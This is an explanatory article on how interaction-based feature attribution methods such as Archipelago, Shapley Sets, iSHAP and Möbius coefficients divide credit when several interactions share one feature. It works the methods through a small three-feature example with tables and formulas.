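# How Interaction-Based Explanations Treat Features That Share a Parent

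## What does it mean for several inputs to share a parent feature?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the inputs. If the output is a sentence's sentiment score, for example, each word receives a number. Interaction-based methods also give numbers to groups of inputs, because inputs often act on the output together. The words "not" and "good" together have an effect that neither has alone. A difficulty arises when one input belongs to several such groups.

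Two words in a sentence share a parent when both depend on the same third word. Universal Dependencies, a project that describes the grammar of many languages in one scheme, gives the example "she wanted to buy and eat an apple" in its annotation guidelines, *Syntax*. Both "she" and "buy" depend on "wanted". Linguists call "wanted" the head and the other two its dependents. ÚFAL's *Introduction to Dependency Grammar and Treebanks*, lecture slides from Charles University in Prague, also uses the terms "parent" and "child". Suppose a language model combines "wanted" with "she" to one effect and with "buy" to another. An explanation then has two joint effects to report, both involving "wanted".

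### Features, baselines and interactions

A *feature* is one input to a model, such as a word, an image region or a column in a table. Measuring what a feature contributes means comparing the output with and without it, but most models cannot run with an input missing. The usual solution is to replace the feature with a *baseline*, a neutral input that represents its absence, so any score computed this way is relative to the baseline. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, replaced absent words with a blank token and absent image regions with zeros. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, mention a padding token as another option. They also warn that a model may behave erratically on such inputs, which can be unlike anything in its training data.

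Given a baseline, the *value function* v assigns to each set of features S the model's output v(S) when the features in S keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. The *main effect* of a feature is the part of the output it contributes by itself, which here means the change from the baseline output when only that feature is present. Many methods also aim for *completeness*, which requires all the scores to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

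The remaining term is *interaction*. For two variables, Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), put it in plain words: they interact if the change in output from altering one of them depends on the value of the other. The general definition covers groups of any size. In the form that Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use, a set I of at least two features is a non-additive interaction of a function f if and only if there are no functions f_i for which

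$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in I} f_i\left(x_{\setminus\{i\}}\right)$$

where each f_i ignores the feature x_i. To test a set, then, one tries to write f as a sum of pieces, one piece per member, each leaving that member out. If no such sum exists, the members have a joint effect. The function x₁ + x₂ passes easily into two pieces. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, does not, and so x₁ and x₂ interact in it.

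Interaction in this sense depends on the scale of the output. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the concept in statistics, points out that a nonlinear transformation of the scale can sometimes remove an interaction. For instance, two positive numbers interact in their product but not in the logarithm of that product, which is the sum of their logarithms. A classifier may therefore have an interaction in its probabilities but none in its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu work with logits.

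It follows from the definition that every subset of a higher-order interaction, down to pairs, is itself an interaction. The wording in *META-ANOVA* (2024) allows a sum of "k (or fewer)" functions, which makes the proof almost immediate. If {1,2} is not an interaction, then f is the sum of one function that ignores x₁ and another that ignores x₂. Adding a third function that ignores x₃ and equals zero everywhere makes f a sum of three functions, each leaving out one of the three features, so {1,2,3} is not an interaction either. A three-way interaction therefore needs all three of its pairs. The reverse does not hold. For example, x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ contains all three pairs but no three-way interaction, since each product leaves out one variable.

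The definition allows interactions to share features. Tsang, Cheng and Liu give the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which contains the interactions {1,2} and {2,3,4}, both of which include x₂. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu also say that the definition does not require interactions to be disjoint, although their own method puts each feature in exactly one set.

### Three meanings of a shared parent

The phrase "shared parent" can refer to something in the model, in the grammar of a sentence or in the data, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

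Several inputs share a parent feature in the model when two or more interactions have that feature in common. This is a property of the function the model computes, so one can in principle establish it by running the model on different inputs, without consulting a grammar or a training set. An interaction is a set, so it has no direction, and "parent" is here just a convenient name for the feature with several partners.

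In a parse tree, words share a parent when they depend on the same head word. *Universal Dependencies* (De Marneffe et al., 2021) describes dependency as "a binary asymmetrical relation", drawn as an arrow from head to dependent. In its example "the army completely destroyed the city in a day", the words "army", "completely", "city" and "day" all depend on "destroyed". A linguist can draw this tree without reference to any model. The tree is the same even if the model is a sentiment classifier that adds up a fixed score per word, and so has no interactions between words.

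Models can also combine words that don't depend on each other grammatically. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu report a non-additive effect between "bad" and "awful" in a film review that strings together "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" before "movie". Both adjectives depend on the noun, so the interaction is between two children and does not include their parent. Jumelet and Zuidema, who compared interaction scores with parse trees, describe it as an assumption that a word should interact strongly with its parent, and they expect other interactions to play a role as well.

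In the data, a shared parent is a common cause. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and electricity use for cooling, so the two rise and fall together. A model that adds them has no interaction between them, however strong the correlation. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, illustrate the difference with two functions. X₂ and X₃ are related only in the data when the function is X₁ + X₂ + X₃ and X₂ = αX₃, and only in the model when the function is X₁ + 2X₂X₃ and the features are independent. Real datasets often have both kinds of relation. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, predicted house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude were of limited use alone but highly predictive together, which is an interaction. Proximity to the ocean was useful alone, but the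 two coordinates could replace it, which is a statistical dependence.

Sharing a grammatical head is also different from occurring together in the data. "She" and "buy" share the head "wanted" whether or not they appear together more often than chance. "Goal" and "referee" do appear together more often than chance because football is their common cause, but they may never share a head.

None of the three implies either of the others, though one can make another more likely. For example, a model trained on grammatical text may well have learned some grammar. Friedman and Popescu describe a less welcome link, in which a model fitted to highly correlated features can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the relationship it is meant to capture, even if its predictions are very accurate. Such an interaction really is in the model, but it would be a mistake to read it as a discovery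 about the world.

### An example with three features

A small function makes it possible to compare methods by number:

f(p, a, b) = p + 2pa + 3pb

Each input is 0 or 1, the baseline is (0,0,0), and the input to explain is (1,1,1), where f = 6. One may think of p as a head word and of a and b as two words that depend on it, although the arithmetic does not need this reading. The value function has eight entries:

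| Features present | none | p | a | b | p, a | p, b | a, b | p, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The main effect of p is 1, while a and b have no main effect because neither changes the output when p is absent. But p interacts with both. When b is absent, switching p on raises the output by 1 if a is absent and by 3 if a is present, so the joint effect of p and a is the difference, 2. When a is absent, switching p on raises the output by 1 if b is absent and by 4 if b is present, so the joint effect of p and b is 3.

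The features a and b do not interact with each other. With p present, switching a on raises the output by 2 whether b is there (from 4 to 6) or not (from 1 to 3). With p absent, switching a on has no effect in either case. The formula shows the same thing, since f is the sum of p + 2pa, which does not depend on b, and 3pb, which does not depend on a. By the subset property, {p, a, b} is not a three-way interaction, because the pair {a, b} is not an interaction. Friedman and Popescu single out the question of whether a variable with two partners interacts with each of them separately or whether all three also act jointly. In this example, p interacts with a and b separately.

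If features are nodes and interactions are lines between them, the function looks like this:

```
         2             3
   a --------- p --------- b
```

Similar structures appear in real sentences. In an example from *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), "fun" forms one pair with "plot" and another with "confusing".

No line joins a and b under the definition of interaction above, but *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) uses a stricter notion of additivity, under which two features that share a partner are themselves non-additive. Separating a from b would require grouping p with one of them. Neither grouping recovers the total of 6, since {p, a} and {b} give 3 + 0, while {a} and {p, b} give 0 + 4.

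### What ordinary Shapley values hide

The Shapley value is the best-known way of giving each feature a single score. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. For n features, with N the set of all of them, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the same as adding the features one at a time, noting how much the output rises when i arrives, and averaging over every possible order of arrival. Three features can arrive in six orders:

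| Order of arrival | Gain from p | Gain from a | Gain from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| p, b, a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a, p, b | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b, p, a | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, p | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, p | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **1** | **1.5** |

The three scores add up to 6, as completeness requires. When a function has no interactions larger than pairs, there is also a shortcut for computing them, because each feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of every pairwise interaction it takes part in. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) sets out this decomposition for Shapley values in general. Here it gives 1 + 2/2 + 3/2 = 3.5 for p, 0 + 2/2 = 1 for a, and 0 + 3/2 = 1.5 for b.

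Splitting a joint effect equally between two inputs is one of several conventions. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) considers the function x₁x₂² + x₃ as its inputs move from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). The joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and the Shapley value gives each of them one half because it compares only "present" with "absent". A method that follows the output along the whole straight path gives x₁ one third and x₂ two thirds, because x₂ is squared.

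A larger problem for a shared parent is that the single score adds everything up. Anyone who knows the formula for f can see that p's 3.5 consists of 1 from p itself, 1 from its interaction with a and 1.5 from its interaction with b. Someone who has only the three scores cannot recover this. Quite different functions produce the same scores:

| Function | Shapley values (p, a, b) | Part of p's score due to a | Part of p's score due to b | Output without a | Output without b |
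|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + 2pa + 3pb | 3.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2p + a + 3pb | 3.5, 1, 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2.5p + 2pa + 1.5b | 3.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3.5p + a + 1.5b | 3.5, 1, 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

In the last function, p has no interaction partners. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states the broader limitation that one cannot assess interactions among features from individual Shapley values. Jumelet and Zuidema make the same criticism of single-feature scores in general, in which interactions are "lumped together" with each feature's own effect.

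The last two columns of the table suggest that this loss matters in practice. In the three-feature example, removing feature a lowers the output by 2, so subtracting its score of 1 would give the wrong result. Sivill and Flach raise this objection with their function X₁ + 2X₂X₃. At the input (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, all three features receive a Shapley value of 1, yet changing X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of changing X₁.

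## What happens to a shared parent when each feature may belong to only one set?

Scoring groups of features can reveal what single-feature scores hide. Several methods divide the features into non-overlapping sets and give each set one score. This works well as long as no two interactions share a feature. When interactions share a parent, such a method must either put the parent and all its children into one set or separate the parent from some of its children.

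The clearest case is Archipelago, a method that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu presented in 2020. Its ArchDetect component finds which features interact, and its ArchAttribute component scores the resulting sets.

### How Archipelago builds its sets

ArchDetect starts with pairs. For features i and j it holds all other features fixed and compares four outputs: with both present, with only i, with only j, and with neither. If S is the set of other features that are present, the strength of the interaction in that context is

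$$\omega_{ij}(S)=\left(\frac{v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)}{h_i h_j}\right)^2$$

Here h_i is the distance between feature i's actual and baseline values, and it equals 1 throughout the three-feature example. The expression is zero when the two features act additively in that context. Squaring prevents joint effects with opposite signs in different contexts from canceling out.

The number of contexts doubles with each extra feature, so checking them all would take too long. ArchDetect therefore averages over just two: one with all other features present and one with all of them absent. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu explain the first choice with an image classifier that reports a cat only if it detects an ear, a nose and fur. The ear and nose interact only when the fur is present. The second context matches the one in which ArchAttribute later computes its scores.

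| Pair | Third feature present | Third feature absent | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, a | (6 − 4 − 0 + 0)² = 4 | (3 − 1 − 0 + 0)² = 4 | 4 |
| p, b | (6 − 3 − 0 + 0)² = 9 | (4 − 1 − 0 + 0)² = 9 | 9 |
| a, b | (6 − 3 − 4 + 1)² = 0 | (0 − 0 − 0 + 0)² = 0 | 0 |

So the detector finds both of p's partners and correctly reports nothing between a and b.

Two contexts can still miss interactions. If a rule fires only when three particular features are present and three others are absent, all 15 pairs among these six features get a strength of zero, because neither context brings the rule close to firing. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu assume that such cases don't occur for interactions of more than three features, arguing that a blank token has no meaning and should not combine with real words to produce anything special. This assumption is plausible for text, but less so for a table in which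 zero is an ordinary value.

After detecting interacting pairs, ArchDetect merges any that share a feature and repeats this until no feature is in two sets. Features without a partner become sets of one. The subset property from the previous section guarantees that merging the pairs recovers any larger interaction. But ArchDetect also merges pairs when no larger interaction exists, as in the example, where {p,a} and {p,b} become {p,a,b}.

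*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses the same kind of merging for neural additive models, which are sums of small networks that each read only a few features. It describes the usual procedure, union-find, in which each feature starts in its own set and each interaction unites the sets that contain its members. Two features end up in the same set exactly when a chain of overlapping interactions connects them. If a parent p forms a pair with each of its children c₁ to c_k, the first pair gives the set {p,c₁} and each further pair adds one child, so the k pairs become a single set of k + 1 features. Any other features that interact with a child also join this set.

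A parse tree connects every word in a sentence to every other word through some chain of dependencies. If a model's interactions matched the tree exactly, Archipelago would therefore put the whole sentence in one set. The only score would be the model's output minus the baseline output, which can be computed without any explanation method.

### Where the proof needs disjoint sets

ArchAttribute scores a set I by switching its features on while everything else stays at the baseline:

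$$\phi(I)=v(I)-v(\varnothing)$$

In the phrase "not very bad", for instance, the score of {very, bad} is the change in output when these two words appear without "not". The score includes both main effects and interactions within the set. *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanations, distinguishes a group's joint influence from its interaction influence, and ArchAttribute measures joint influence. The set {p,a} gets 3, of which 1 is p's main effect and 2 is the interaction.

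Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu chose this kind of score deliberately. In their film review, "bad" and "awful" together are less negative than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive. A reader who saw a positive score next to "bad, awful" would probably conclude that the model had misunderstood the words. ArchAttribute gives the pair a negative score, as one would expect.

They also propose an axiom called Set Attribution. Suppose f is a sum of functions of disjoint feature sets, and each function is zero for some input. A method satisfies the axiom if it gives each set the value of its own function. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the pair {x₁,x₂} should get the value of x₁x₂, and x₃ should get its own value. ArchAttribute satisfies the axiom if every function is zero at the baseline. However, the axiom barely constrains how a method treats a shared parent. The three-feature example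 does not split into functions of smaller disjoint sets, so the axiom requires only that {p,a,b} gets 6.

Completeness is the property for which the partition really matters. The proof begins by writing f as a constant plus one term for each feature and each interaction. These terms may overlap. Merging then combines the overlapping ones, which leaves

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(x_{I_i})+b$$

with disjoint sets I₁ to I_k. Let x* be the input and x′ the baseline. Switching on the set I_i gives

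$$\phi(I_i)=\Bigl[g_i(x^*_{I_i})+\sum_{j\neq i}g_j(x'_{I_j})+b\Bigr]-\Bigl[g_i(x'_{I_i})+\sum_{j\neq i}g_j(x'_{I_j})+b\Bigr]$$

The two sums over j cancel, which leaves g_i at the input minus g_i at the baseline. Adding these differences over all sets gives f(x*) − f(x′).

The cancellation requires disjoint sets. The other terms stay at their baseline values only if none of them contains a feature that was just switched on. Without merging, one could write the example as g₁(p,a) = p + 2pa and g₂(p,b) = 3pb. Scoring {p,b} switches on p, which also raises g₁ from 0 to 1. The pair therefore gets 4, although its own term contributes only 3. The pair {p,a} gets 3, so the two scores add up to 7 instead of 6.

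Suppose a parent has main effect m and k children, and the only interactions are those between the parent and each child. Every parent-child pair's score then contains m, so the total is too high by (k − 1)m. With ten children, the explanation would count the parent's main effect ten times. If the parent has no main effect, the total is correct even though the sets overlap. For 2pa + 3pb, the overlapping sets get 2 and 3, which correctly add to 5. Disjoint sets therefore guarantee completeness, but overlapping sets can also satisfy it.

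The other option is to avoid the overlap by leaving p with only one child. As the previous section noted, this loses part of the total. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu also consider a complementary score, which measures how much the output falls when a set is removed from the full input. They prove that it too is complete for properly merged sets. Comparing the two scores shows where the missing part goes:

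| Sets | ArchAttribute scores | Total | Scores by removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p,a}, {b} | 3, 0 | 3 | 6, 3 | 9 |
| {p,b}, {a} | 4, 0 | 4 | 6, 2 | 8 |
| {p,a,b} | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Grouping the shared parent p with a puts p and b in different sets, even though the interaction between them contributes 3. ArchAttribute never switches on p and b together, so its scores omit the 3. Removing either {p,a} or b destroys the interaction, so removal scores count the 3 twice.

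### What the merged score leaves out

Merging gets the total right but hides which child did what. All of the following functions give Archipelago the same set, {p,a,b}, and the same score:

| Function | Strength of (p,a) | Strength of (p,b) | Strength of (a,b) | Score of {p,a,b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + 2pa + 3pb | 4 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| p + 3pa + 2pb | 9 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| p + 8pa − 3pb | 64 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
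| 6pab | 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 |

In p + 8pa − 3pb, feature b lowers the output by 3 whenever p is present, but a picture that colours each set by its score would still show b as positive. In 6pab, all three features act jointly rather than in two separate pairs. The pair strengths differ between these functions, so someone who keeps ArchDetect's intermediate results can recover part of what merging hides, but not the signs, which squaring removes.

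In practice, merging every pair with non-zero strength could easily put all features into one set, because few pairs in a neural network are likely to have a strength of exactly zero. The published version of the paper says that a threshold before merging may be needed to keep the sets small. Its examples use the three strongest pairs for sentences and the five strongest for chest X-rays. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, had asked in its meta-review for a discussion of how to pick thresholds. The main text of the final version describes a slider that lets users vary the threshold but gives no rule for setting it. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for image classifiers, instead fixed the number of sets at five for both Archipelago and its own method.

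The choice of pairs changes the total score as well as how the features are grouped. In the example, when no pairs are selected, p scores 1 and the other features score 0. When only the strongest pair is selected, {p,b} scores 4 and a scores 0. The scores add up to 6 only when both pairs are selected. The completeness proof covers only this last case, because it assumes that the sets contain every interaction in the model.

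A feature's apparent effect can even change sign. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu demonstrate their slider on a review that calls a film predictable but says "it jumps through the expected hoops with style". When no pairs are selected, "predictable" and "but" are negative. As the slider moves, they merge with the positive phrase and turn positive. The effect of "predictable" itself has not changed. Its colour now shows the score of a larger set, and the reader cannot tell whether the word raises or lowers that score. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu present the change of sign as an insight into the model, and it may be one.

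### Are there good reasons to merge?

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu give two reasons for merging. It produces "compact and simpler visualizations", and it makes the scores identifiable, meaning only one set of scores is possible.

One reasonable argument for partitioning features is that it keeps explanations short. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* gives the example of a bicycle rental prediction for which NSHAP, a method that scores every subset of features, produced 751 non-zero values. That is too many values to read easily, whereas a partition never has more scores than there are features.

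But a shared parent alone does not cause that explosion. A parent with k children has k pairwise interactions, which with the k + 1 main effects makes at most 2k + 1 numbers. The three-feature example needs only three (1 for p, 2 for p with a, and 3 for p with b), as many as ordinary Shapley values need. The count grows quickly when a model has many large interactions, rather than several small ones that share a feature. So compactness seems to me a good reason to leave out weak interactions, but a poor reason to merge a few strong ones.

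Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu criticise MAHE (Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations) over identifiability. Tsang, Sun and colleagues proposed this method in *Can I trust you more?* (2018). MAHE changes the input slightly many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simpler model to them. The simpler model is the sum of a constant, one term for each feature and one term for each detected interaction. An interaction's score is the value of its term at the input. Two interactions can contain the same feature.

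Overlap makes the terms ambiguous. One can add any function of p to the term for {p,a} and subtract it from the term for {p,b}, and the sum stays the same. All of these versions reproduce the eight outputs of the example perfectly:

| Term for {p,a} | Term for {p,b} | Scores at the input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + 2pa | 3pb | 3, 3 | 6 |
| 2pa | p + 3pb | 2, 4 | 6 |
| −9p + 2pa | 10p + 3pb | −7, 13 | 6 |

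More data would not distinguish the versions, because they always give the same outputs. With disjoint sets, only a constant can move between terms, and subtracting the baseline value removes constants.

Tsang, Sun and colleagues were aware of part of the problem. MAHE fits the single-feature terms first, freezes them, and trains the interaction terms on the remaining error. If all eight combinations in the example have equal weight, the single-feature fit is 3.5p + a + 1.5b − 1.25, and the remaining error is

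$$2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(a-\tfrac12\right)+3\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

MAHE can then add the interactions one at a time without changing earlier terms. If it does, it recovers these two products, which equal 0.5 and 0.75 at the input. But MAHE also allows retraining all interaction terms together, which lets a function of p move between them as before. Freezing therefore fixes the single-feature scores, but not always how the rest is divided between two overlapping pairs.

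The criticism of MAHE is correct, but it is a weaker reason for merging sets in Archipelago. ArchAttribute does not fit any terms. It scores a set by taking the difference between two outputs of the original model, so {p,a} gets 3 whether or not another set contains p. Overlap would leave each score unambiguous and make only the total wrong. The total can also be corrected without merging. Here, subtracting the shared feature's score once gives 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. Methods that score p and each pair separately build such a correction into their rules.

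### Shapley Sets and iSHAP

Shapley Sets, the method of Sivill and Flach, finds the same sets by a different search. It tests one feature against all the others as a block. If the output for the feature and the block together differs from the sum of their separate contributions, the method splits the block in half and repeats the test until it reaches individual features. It groups any feature that interacts with the first one, then tests the group against the remaining features in the same way.

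With the example's input and baseline as the test points, the method first tests a against {p,b}. The result is 6 − 4 − 0 = 2, so a interacts with the block. Splitting the block shows that a interacts with p (3 − 1 − 0 = 2) but not with b (0 − 0 − 0 = 0). The new group {a,p} does interact with b, since 6 − 0 − 3 = 3, so b joins the group through its interaction with p, and the method gives {p,a,b} its value of 6. Sivill and Flach prove that this equals the group's Shapley value when each group counts as one player, because groups found this way do not interact with each other and so each adds the same amount regardless of order.

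They acknowledge that for X₁X₂X₃ the method returns a single score for all three features, which explains little. The example shows that the limitation also arises without a three-way interaction, since it is enough for features to share one interaction partner.

Their tests could not have revealed this, because all three of their synthetic functions with interactions in the model consist of groups that share no features, such as 2X₂X₃ and sin(2X₅ + X₆). Their definition of a feature's correct score is also the value of its whole group. Shapley Sets had an error of exactly zero on these functions, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors between 0.335 and 1.143. This is good evidence that the search finds disjoint groups, but weaker evidence that a group score is the right answer, since the definition of "correct" assumes it.

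Shapley Sets also depends on a threshold for how large a difference must be to count as an interaction. With a threshold of 2.5, the example splits into {p,b} and {a}, with scores of 4 and 0. The threshold seems to affect results on real data too. On a diabetes dataset, the scores differed from the prediction by 0.021 or 0.017 on average, depending on the value function, while an approximation of ordinary Shapley values differed by 0.004. Sivill and Flach attribute the high variance in their result largely to the threshold. On a housing dataset, however, Shapley Sets came closer to the prediction than the approximation did.

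iSHAP, the method of *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, treats the choice of sets as a trade-off. It looks for the partition Π that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}$$

The squared error measures how much of the output the sets leave unexplained when scored separately. The other part of the objective is a penalty, weighted by λ, that counts the pairs inside each set. To limit the search, iSHAP first tests whether each pair's average interaction differs from zero and connects the two features if it does. Features can share a set only if a path connects them. Because the test averages joint effects without squaring them, opposite effects in different contexts can cancel, so the test may miss such pairs, a risk accepted in the paper.

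iSHAP normally computes v by averaging over data, but the baseline version works for the example. The test connects p with a and p with b, which leaves these candidates:

| Partition | Sum of v | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p}, {a}, {b} | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| {p,a}, {b} | 3 | 9 | λ |
| {p,b}, {a} | 4 | 4 | λ |
| {p,a,b} | 6 | 0 | 3λ |

The partition {a,b}, {p} is also possible because a path runs through p, but it is never chosen because it has an error of 25 plus a penalty. For λ below 2, iSHAP puts all three features in one set. Between 2 and 21, it groups p with b, the stronger partner, and leaves a alone. Above 21, it keeps all three apart. These thresholds also depend on the units of the output. Multiplying every output by ten would raise them to 200 and 2,100, so rescaling can move a into a different set without any change in the model's structure.

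Once it has the sets, iSHAP treats each one as a player and computes Shapley values. For the partition {p,b}, {a}, the first set gets 5 and the second gets 1. Unlike ArchAttribute scores, these values always add up to 6, because the Shapley value divides the interaction that the partition has cut. Here that is the interaction of 2 between p and a, and half of it goes to each set. iSHAP also returns the graph of connected pairs, so a user can at least see that p and a interact.

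The paper's medical example looks very much like a case of a shared parent. A model predicts whether a hospitalised Covid-19 patient will survive, and iSHAP puts age, hypertension and diabetes into one set. According to the commentary, both conditions do less harm to this patient because he or she is only 55. That explanation concerns age combined with each condition, but the set has only one score, which does not show how much of the benefit concerns hypertension and how much concerns diabetes.

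The same limitation affects how to read iSHAP's test results. To check how well explanations predict a model's behaviour, the experimenters built new inputs by taking each feature at random from one of two existing cases, then added up the corresponding scores. iSHAP did best, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.9 on a credit dataset, against 0.6 to 0.7 for its competitors. But a set has no score for when only some of its members change, so the experimenters replaced any new input that split a set. The result therefore covers only changes that leave the sets whole, and not the case where a changes and p does not.

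### What happens when the partition changes

A group's score can also differ from the sum of its members' scores. With ArchAttribute, this happens whenever features interact, as when p, a and b get 1, 0 and 0 separately but 6 together. In the three-feature example, however, iSHAP's score of 5 for {p,b} equals the sum of the separate Shapley values, 3.5 and 1.5. This equality holds for every function without interactions larger than pairs, because each feature or set receives half of any pairwise interaction that the partition splits.

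Grouping features can change their total credit when an interaction involves more than two features. For the interaction 6pab, p, a and b each get a Shapley value of 2 when treated separately. If p and a form one player, that player and b get 3 each. The combined credit for p and a falls from 4 to 3, and b's rises from 2 to 3, although the model and the input are the same. Someone comparing two explanations with different partitions could mistake this for a difference between models.

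*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to game-theoretic scores, makes the related point that treating a group as a single player ignores what happens inside it. It describes an alternative, the Owen value, which divides the credit among the groups first and then among the members of each group, so every feature keeps a score. This does not solve the problem for a shared parent. With the groups {p,b} and {a}, the Owen values are 3.5 for p, 1 for a and 1.5 for b, which are the same as the Shapley values and do not show the interactions.

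### Recent work on overlapping sets

The iSHAP paper names "multiple interactions per variable" as future work, so it seems to treat the partition as a limitation to remove. *GRANITE*, from 2026, does not require a partition. It defines group explanations for any collection of feature sets, and its illustration uses the interaction influence of pairs. With this measure, two pairs can both contain p without counting p's main effect twice, because neither score includes that effect.

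Other recent methods keep the partition on purpose. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which explains time-series models, groups related variables, cuts time into segments and assigns each value to exactly one combination of variable group and time segment. According to the paper, the method does this because it avoids conflicts when masking parts of the input and because the usual Shapley axioms still apply to the groups.

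In the example, if {p,a} and {p,b} are both players and only {p,a} is present, it is unclear whether p should count as present. If a feature counts as present whenever at least one of its sets is, the two players are worth 3 and 4 alone and 6 together, and their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5. If a feature counts as present only when all its sets are, each player is worth nothing alone, and both Shapley values are 3. Both rules give complete scores for overlapping sets, so the Shapley value does not require a partition. However, the scores depend on which rule is chosen for the shared feature.

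## How do interaction scores divide credit when sets overlap?

To treat overlapping sets as players, we have to decide when the feature they share counts as present. We can avoid this decision by crediting each set only with what it adds beyond its own subsets.

### Möbius coefficients

The *Möbius coefficient* of a set S is the part of the value function that appears only when all members of S are present. Game theorists also know it as the Harsanyi dividend. One obtains it by adding and subtracting the outputs for all subsets of S:

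$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For a single feature this is the main effect, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it is the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the baseline output. The three-feature example gives:

| Set | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| p, a | 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 2 |
| p, b | 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 3 |
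| a, b | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| p, a, b | 6 − 3 − 4 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

These are the coefficients in the formula p + 2pa + 3pb. We can also recover the output for any set of present features by adding the coefficients of all its subsets. When only p and a are present, for instance, the output is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

MAHE did not give a unique division because any function of p could move from the term for {p,a} to the term for {p,b}. Möbius coefficients rule this out by defining every term relative to the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call a function a pure interaction of a set if it depends on exactly the features in that set and equals zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. The terms p + 2pa and −9p + 2pa fail this test because they still equal p and −9p when a is absent. Only 2pa passes, so the term for {p,a} can't include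 any of p's main effect.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function of continuous or binary (0 or 1) inputs splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. With a baseline of zeros, the function 5 + 2x₁² + sin x₂ + 3x₁x₂² splits into the constant 5, the main effects 2x₁² and sin x₂, and the joint term 3x₁x₂².

They also show that this is the only way to score all subsets that meets four conditions. The scores must be complete, and a feature that never affects the output must have no interactions. Adding a function in which a set has a score of zero must leave that set's score unchanged. Finally, if the output stays constant while the features in S vary and all others are at their baseline values, S must get a score of zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend this last condition by arguing that a feature at its baseline value is absent, so an effect that needs another feature does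 not belong to S alone. The argument is reasonable, but this is the condition other researchers reject when a function has interactions of more than two features.

### Adding a three-way term

Suppose the second child adds less once the first is present. Two adjectives that describe the same noun might overlap in this way. The function becomes

f(p, a, b) = p + 2pa + 3pb − pab

and the output at the input falls from 6 to 5. The other seven entries of the value function stay the same. The Möbius coefficients are still 1 for p, 2 for {p,a}, 3 for {p,b} and 0 for {a,b}, and {p,a,b} now has −1.

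With three features, a method can report all of these numbers. But n features have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, so most methods set a *maximum order*, the size of the largest set that receives a score. At a maximum order of two, {p,a,b} gets no score. Dropping its coefficient of −1 would leave scores of 1, 2 and 3, which add to 6, although the output is 5. An index that limits the order therefore needs a rule for assigning the −1 to smaller sets.

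Completeness is one reason to pass a larger set's credit down to its subsets. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give another with the function c·x₁x₂x₃, where c is positive. The Möbius coefficient of {1,2} is zero however large c is, yet the two features jointly raise the output by c when x₃ is present, so their score should presumably grow with c. Patel and colleagues propose an axiom, monotonicity, which requires a set's score to be larger in one model than in another if its joint effect is at least as large in every context and larger in some context. The Banzhaf interaction index, which they favour, satisfies the axiom by averaging over all contexts with equal weight. The paper's formula gives {1,2} a score of c/2, although the text of the example prints c.

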